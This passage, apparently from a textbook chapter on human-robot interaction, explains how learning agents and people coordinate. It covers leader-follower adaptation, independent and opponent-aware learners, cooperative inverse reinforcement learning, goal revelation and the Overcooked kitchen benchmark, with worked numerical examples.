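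One experiment suggests that how fast a machine adapts to a person can determine which of them leads. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023), 20 people moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the person's action h and the hidden action m of a machine that was reducing its own cost. At each step, the machine moved a fraction α of the way from m to h. With the smallest α, people and machine ended up near the Nash equilibrium. With the largest, they ended up near the leader-follower solution in which the person leads, which was better for the person.

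We can see why with an invented cost for the person, h²/2 + hm − 2h + 2, where h is the person's action and m is the machine's. If the machine adjusts m very slowly toward h, the person treats m as fixed and chooses h = 2 − m. Both actions end up at 1, where the person's cost is 1.5. If the machine copies h at once, the person in effect chooses both actions, so the best choice is h = 2/3, with a cost of about 1.33.

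Chasnov and colleagues used an abstract game on a screen, with no robot or risk of collision, but their result fits the earlier observation that a robot that takes a third of a second to compute an action leads during that time. The partner who adjusts more slowly ends up leading, so a robot that responds almost instantly to a visitor may become the follower even if it plans its moves as the leader.

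## Learning alongside a person who is learning too

A visitor who meets the museum robot every morning learns something from each encounter, and the robot may be learning too. Whatever one learns changes the problem the other is trying to solve.

When a program learns alone in an MDP, Q-learning converges to the best policy if it keeps trying every action in every state and gradually reduces its learning rate. This guarantee requires rewards and transition probabilities that stay the same. It no longer holds if a robot treats the visitor as part of the environment and the visitor is learning too. As the visitor's behavior changes, the average reward for each of the robot's actions changes and its earlier estimates become out of date, even though the crossing and the robot's own reward function stay the same.

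In *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*, Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues compared learning algorithms in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Nearly all of the algorithms either failed to cooperate with a copy of themselves or needed hundreds to thousands of rounds to learn to, and few museum visitors would play for that long.

### Two learners who ignore each other

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies the problem in small games where the agents share a reward. Its *independent learners* estimate the value of each of their own actions and ignore what the other agent does. Its *joint-action learners* also observe the other agent's past actions and estimate a value for every combination of the two agents' actions.

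The shared-reward version of the crossing shows how independent learners can get stuck. Passing in either order is worth −2, a standoff −6 and a collision −40. Suppose two robots run the same program. Each starts with estimates of 0, picks the action with the higher estimate (going, if they are equal), and moves that estimate halfway towards the reward it received. In the first encounter both go and collide, so both lower their estimate for going to −20. After that, both yield in every encounter and end up in a standoff, because their estimate for yielding only sinks towards −6 and so stays above −20.

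The robots can stop both yielding if they occasionally try a random action. If one robot goes while the other yields, it receives −2 and raises its estimate for going to −11. A second success raises the estimate to −6.5 and a third to −4.25, which is better than its −6 for yielding, so this robot now goes first and the other keeps yielding. Which robot ends up going first depends on chance. In a similar game without collisions, the independent learners of Claus and Boutilier also settled on one of two equally good joint actions.

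They did worse in a game with three actions each, where both agents receive the number in the table:

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **A plays 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

While both agents still choose at random, action 3 has the best average reward for each of them, so both move towards playing it, which earns 5 each. Once B mostly plays 3, A does better with action 2, which earns 6. B then does better with action 2 as well, which earns 7. They stay there because an agent that switched to action 1 alone would get −30. Joint-action learners can get stuck in the same way, because they also choose the best response to what the other agent has been doing.

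One remedy is optimism. Koppula, Jain and Saxena, in *Anticipatory Planning for Human-Robot Teams*, use a rule under which an agent's estimates can only rise:

q(s, a) ← max{ q(s, a), R + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′) }

Each agent acts as if the other will make the best matching move. In the three-action game, A's estimates end up at 11, 7 and 5 and B's at 11, 7 and 6, so both choose action 1. The rule works only if outcomes don't depend on luck, because one lucky result would permanently inflate an estimate. It also doesn't help at the crossing, because going and yielding both have a best case of −2. A collision never lowers an estimate, so without a further rule for ties the two robots could collide every day.

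### Taking the other's next update into account

An agent can also plan for how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) proposed a method for this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to raise its reward, assuming that the other's policy stays the same. The new method instead calculates that reward using the policy the other will have after its next update.

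In the original crossing table, where each agent has its own reward, let x be the probability that the robot goes and p the probability that the visitor goes. The robot's average payoff V_R changes with x at the rate 3 − 21p, and the visitor's changes with p at the rate 3 − 21x. When both go half the time, both rates are −7.5, so two ordinary learners would start to go less often.

Suppose that the visitor is an ordinary learner who changes p by η(3 − 21x) after each encounter, where η is the visitor's learning rate. A robot that takes this into account adds a second term to its own rate:

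(3 − 21p) + (∂V_R/∂p) · (−21η), where ∂V_R/∂p = 1 − 21x

The factor −21η measures how much a rise in x changes the visitor's next update. With x and p at one half and η at 0.05, the second term is about +10 and the total is about +2.5. The robot therefore goes more often, the visitor learns to go less often, and they end up in the equilibrium the robot prefers.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, two learners using the same method mostly learned to cooperate and to answer defection with defection, while ordinary learners mostly defected. Whether a robot uses its influence over the other player's learning to cooperate or to bully depends on the game.

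The method assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, and that the robot knows or can estimate the other agent's rewards and learning rate. If both agents at the crossing use the method with η = 0.05 and start from the same probability, that probability keeps rising from any starting value until they collide every time. Each behaves like a leader waiting for the other to give way. However, Chasnov and colleagues found that people do respond to how fast a machine learns.

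### When only the person knows the goal

So far each agent has known what it wants, but a household robot may have to help someone whose goal it doesn't know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a Markov game with a shared reward R(s, a, b; θ). Only the person knows θ, which describes what they want. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ. In every period, both observe the state and choose an action, and each sees the other's action only after choosing. The moves are simultaneous because neither policy takes the other's current action as an input.

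Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as well as possible, as though nobody were watching. In the cooperative game, a person can do better by teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot that has watched then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert working alone would make two staples. The robot would conclude that the person wants staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person's items are worth 0.02 less but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

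The same paper tested teaching in a simulated grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A simulated person steered for the first half of the time and the robot for the second. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to inform it than after expert ones. Only one agent acted at a time in this test, so the question of whether one can see the other's current action did not arise.

#### A coordinator for both bodies

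Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute the best pair of policies by reducing the game to a problem with one decision maker. They imagine a coordinator who knows everything both agents have observed, but not θ. In each period the coordinator gives the robot an action a and the person a rule δ, which assigns an action to every possible θ. The person looks up the action for the true θ and carries it out. The robot then rules out every θ to which δ assigns a different action.

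This is a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent plans with probabilities over a hidden part of the state, as POMCoP does. Only θ is hidden, so the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ are all that an optimal pair of policies needs. General team problems in which each agent has its own private history are far harder.

The person doesn't see a before acting but doesn't need to, because the coordinator has told both of them the whole plan in advance. At the shared-reward crossing, such a coordinator would decide who goes first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming a person to follow a set policy is infeasible, and leave equilibrium selection to later work.

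#### A cheaper update

The coordinator also has very many options. If the person has 3 actions and there are 6 possible goals, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules δ. If the robot also has 3 actions, the coordinator chooses among 729 × 3 = 2,187 pairs of a rule and a robot action in every period. Each additional goal triples that number.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid listing the rules. They consider one robot plan at a time, consisting of a current action a and a future plan v(b) for each action b that the person might take. The person knows θ and therefore the full state, so the program can compute what each b is worth to the person under that plan:

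Q(s, b) = Σ T(s′ | s, a, b) · V(s′ | v(b))

where V(s′ | v(b)) is the value of continuing from s′ with the robot's plan v(b). For each θ, the program keeps only the best b. The coordinator's choice shrinks from 2,187 pairs to 3 robot actions, and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal.

They tested the update on a cooking task in which a person and a robot prepare ingredients and the robot doesn't know the recipe.

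| Possible recipes | Standard update | Cheaper update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

The formula for Q contains the robot's current action a, so the simulated person knows a when choosing b. In the trust model's notation, the human policy is f(s, a), as in a turn-taking model. Knowing a makes no difference for a perfectly rational person, because the coordinator had already told the person the plan. Both agents want the same outcome and neither gains by randomising, so choosing a and b together gives the same value as choosing a first and then the best b.

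The difference appears when the robot meets someone who hasn't been told the plan. Malik and colleagues also model people who make mistakes, by having them choose better actions with higher probability, but these people still base their choices on values that depend on a. In a simultaneous task, a real person would have to predict a from earlier periods. If that prediction is unreliable, the planner overestimates the result, as the leader-follower planner did at the crossing.

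Their small pilot study with people fits the formula because the robot moved first and the participants saw its move. Twelve people worked with two virtual robots, one trained with the cooperative game and one with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Each person had two steps to complete a recipe. The cooperative robot succeeded significantly more often than the other only when there were five possible recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the cooperative robot, but the researchers had described it as a student that expected to be taught and the other as an observer, which may have influenced the ratings. Many participants said they behaved similarly with both.

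Simulations by Malik and colleagues suggest that the person's willingness to teach matters more than the robot's training. In the cooperative solution, someone who wants soup starts with tomatoes, because the alternative recipe, a sandwich, contains none. Someone who wants a sandwich waits for a step, which wastes time but lets the robot infer that soup is not the goal. The pair prepared the right recipe more than 90 percent of the time on average when the simulated person taught this way, even if the person made some mistakes, compared with about 70 percent when a rational simulated person didn't teach. A robot trained on rational people who don't teach did just as well with a person who taught as the robots trained with the cooperative game.

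#### Larger goal spaces, and what behaviour reveals

The more efficient update still goes through every possible θ. *AssistanceZero* (2025) says earlier experiments with such games had about ten or fewer possible rewards, small grids and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. Its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters, so no program could list them all. The paper instead draws on techniques for solving large games, modelling human behaviour and training collaborative agents, but keeps the basic form of a Markov game with a shared reward.

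A robot that doesn't know a person's goal can learn about it only if people with different goals act differently and their actions lead to visibly different results. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) measures this with *goal revelation*, the number of bits an observer learns about the person's goal by watching the sequence of states. In the paper's Markov game, the robot never observes the goal. The robot and the person move simultaneously, so neither agent's policy depends on the other's current action.

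Revealing a goal is different from achieving it. Suppose a museum has two exits, and a robot always opens the one that the visitor is not walking towards. Anyone who knew this rule could tell from the open door which exit the visitor wanted, but the visitor could never leave through it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that swapping outcomes in this way leaves revelation unchanged. In their example with two goals, revelation is 0.9 bits whether the person reaches the intended goal 90 percent of the time or never.

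The converse does hold. If people can reliably reach whichever of several distinct goals they pursue, their behaviour must reveal some information about that goal, at least 0.53 bits in the 90 percent case. The paper also warns against rewarding a robot for how much influence it gives a person. In one example with four goals and three steps, a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about gives them 9 bits of influence, while a robot that lets them reach every goal gives only 3.7 bits.

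These results come from proofs and simulations without human participants. They support making the robot's reward in the cooperative game depend on the person's θ. That reward measures whether the person gets the right outcome, so the robot gains nothing by learning the person's goal and then working against it.

### Training with a simulated partner

Koppula and colleagues learned policies for a robot and a simulated person together, before the robot worked with real people. They used videos of people doing household tasks, such as setting a table or following a recipe, to model the effects of actions. They modelled the human partner in three ways. The first partner followed the habits seen in the videos, the second usually took the action that was best for the pair, and the third adapted by mixing the two, with weights that depended on how much reward each approach produced. The robot's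 policy stayed fixed after training.

The robots were tested first against recorded human actions, and then in a simulator with five people, where the person and the robot each chose an action from the same state. The baseline treated human actions as part of the environment's transition probabilities. Savings are relative to one person working alone, and a conflict is a step in which the robot's action clashed with the person's.

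| Human model | Time saved, recordings | Time saved, user study | Conflicts, recordings | Conflicts, user study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the environment | 13.8% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 2.7% |
| Usually optimal | 31.2% | 40.4% | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Follows habits | 33.4% | 32.7% | 11.9% | 4.4% |
| Adaptive | 36.5% | 45.5% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

The habit model beat the usually optimal one on the recordings, where the program had already seen other videos of the same people, but did worse than it with new people. The people in the recordings also worked alone and could not react to the robot, so only the user study shows whether partners adapted. That study had only five participants, but the robot trained with an adaptive partner saved the most time in both tests. The conflicts increased because the robots that modelled the person separately took on more of the work.

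### A person who learns what the robot can do

People also have to learn about the robot. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) studies a shared-reward game in which the robot knows the payoffs and the person has partly wrong beliefs about them. The robot chooses a row of the payoff matrix, and the person responds with the action that seems best to them. After seeing the outcome, the person learns the true payoffs in that row with probability 0.9, but learns nothing about the other rows.

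In the experiment, a person and a robot arm cleared a table three times. The arm would knock a bin off the table unless the person moved the bins, and it could not lift the farther bottle while that bottle was full of water. Each payoff is the number of objects that end up in the bins.

| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
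| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first people only clear the cups, because they have no reason to do more. If a robot tries for both bottles in every round, its expected reward is 0 in the first, 3.6 in the second and 3.96 in the third, or 7.56 in total. The alternative planner was based on the assumption that a person who learns anything learns the whole table, so it started with the nearer bottle, which brings 1 instead of 0, and tried for both afterwards. But a person who has seen the bin fall still doesn't know about the heavy bottle. If the row-by-row model is right, a robot using this planner has expected rewards of 1, 0 and 3.6, or 4.6 in total.

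With 60 participants, the robot that assumed row-by-row learning earned 42 percent more on average. The difference was 52 percent in a version where the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next and told the robot whether they had learned. People learned a little more slowly than the model assumed. After the first failure with both bottles, 73 percent gave the best response in the next round, rather than the assumed 90 percent.

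This is a turn-taking model, since the person responds to the row the robot has just chosen. The arm's slowness made this partly realistic. Five participants who emptied the bottle before seeing the arm fail said they had enough time to do so before the robot reached it.

### Saying what comes next

Even an algorithm that learns quickly may fail to cooperate with people when interests conflict. Oudah and colleagues had people play two games for about 50 rounds each, against another person or an algorithm. In the first game, two players moved through a maze at the same time. If both chose the cooperative gate, each scored 16 points. If only one took the shorter route, that player scored 22 and the other 0. If both tried it, each scored 7. In the second game, players took turns picking blocks and scored for certain combinations. They did best by alternating between the 40-point set and the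 10-point set from round to round.

One algorithm, mega-S++, chooses among ready-made strategies and keeps one as long as its payoff exceeds a running average of past payoffs. It quickly learned to cooperate with copies of itself in the maze. It often failed to cooperate with people, who also often failed to cooperate with each other. The researchers then added *cheap talk*, non-binding messages that don't directly change the payoffs, which a small humanoid robot spoke for the algorithm. Some messages only commented on what had happened, while others also announced plans, such as an offer to cooperate and a threat to punish cheating. After carrying out a punishment, the robot said that it forgave the player.

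The table shows how many of the 12 pairs in each condition reached the most cooperative outcome. The published counts include halves, presumably for pairs that fell between two outcomes.

| Partner | Maze | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Person, no talking | 3 | 2 |
| Person, free conversation | 12 | 7 |
| mega-S++, silent | 5 | 1.5 |
| mega-S++, comments on the past | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| mega-S++, comments and plans | 9.5 | 9 |

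In the last ten rounds, mega-S++ earned significantly more with comments and plans than in silence. The same robot also delivered comments without plans, which made no significant difference, so the improvement can't be due only to having a robot in the room. Another algorithm, CFR, which has done well at poker, never reached the cooperative outcome with anyone in either game.

The block game also shows that players can see each other's moves and still fail to coordinate well. Players saw every earlier pick before making their own, but only 2 of 12 human pairs found the best arrangement without talking, because it required a shared understanding about future rounds. Announcing a plan provides some of that understanding. In a simultaneous game, both agents know the announcement when they choose, although the speaker may not follow the plan.

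### Partners in the kitchen

Researchers who train agents to cooperate often test them in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two cooks make soup. Both cooks act in the same time step and share the reward for each soup they deliver. An agent can easily train for millions of steps with a copy of itself, which is called *self-play*. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues found that agents trained this way did very well with their copies in five kitchen layouts but much worse with people. Agents that trained with a model of a human player, built from recordings of people's games, did better with real people than self-play agents did.

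Through self-play, each agent had learned to rely on a partner that always acted efficiently and at the expected moment. In a narrow kitchen, two copies of an agent may learn that the cook carrying an onion always passes on the left. A person doesn't know this and may step to the wrong side, a situation in which the agent has no useful experience. The same convention problem arose at the crossing, but here nobody chose the convention or told the person about it.

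Two papers from 2025 suggest that variety in training can solve much of this. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler and colleagues expanded self-play to include situations that an agent might face with an unfamiliar partner. Agents trained separately in this way worked well together in the original kitchens. Gessler and colleagues conclude that earlier failures came mostly from situations that agents never met in self-play, and that the original game is a poor test of harder coordination problems. Their new version of the game adds chance events and information that only one cook has.

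Jha and colleagues, in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept a single training partner and varied the kitchen instead, using a program that can generate billions of layouts. Their agents worked better with real people than agents trained with the competing methods they tested. An agent that has practised in so many kitchens can't depend on a convention that works in only one, so it has to learn habits that are useful almost anywhere, such as keeping out of the other cook's way.
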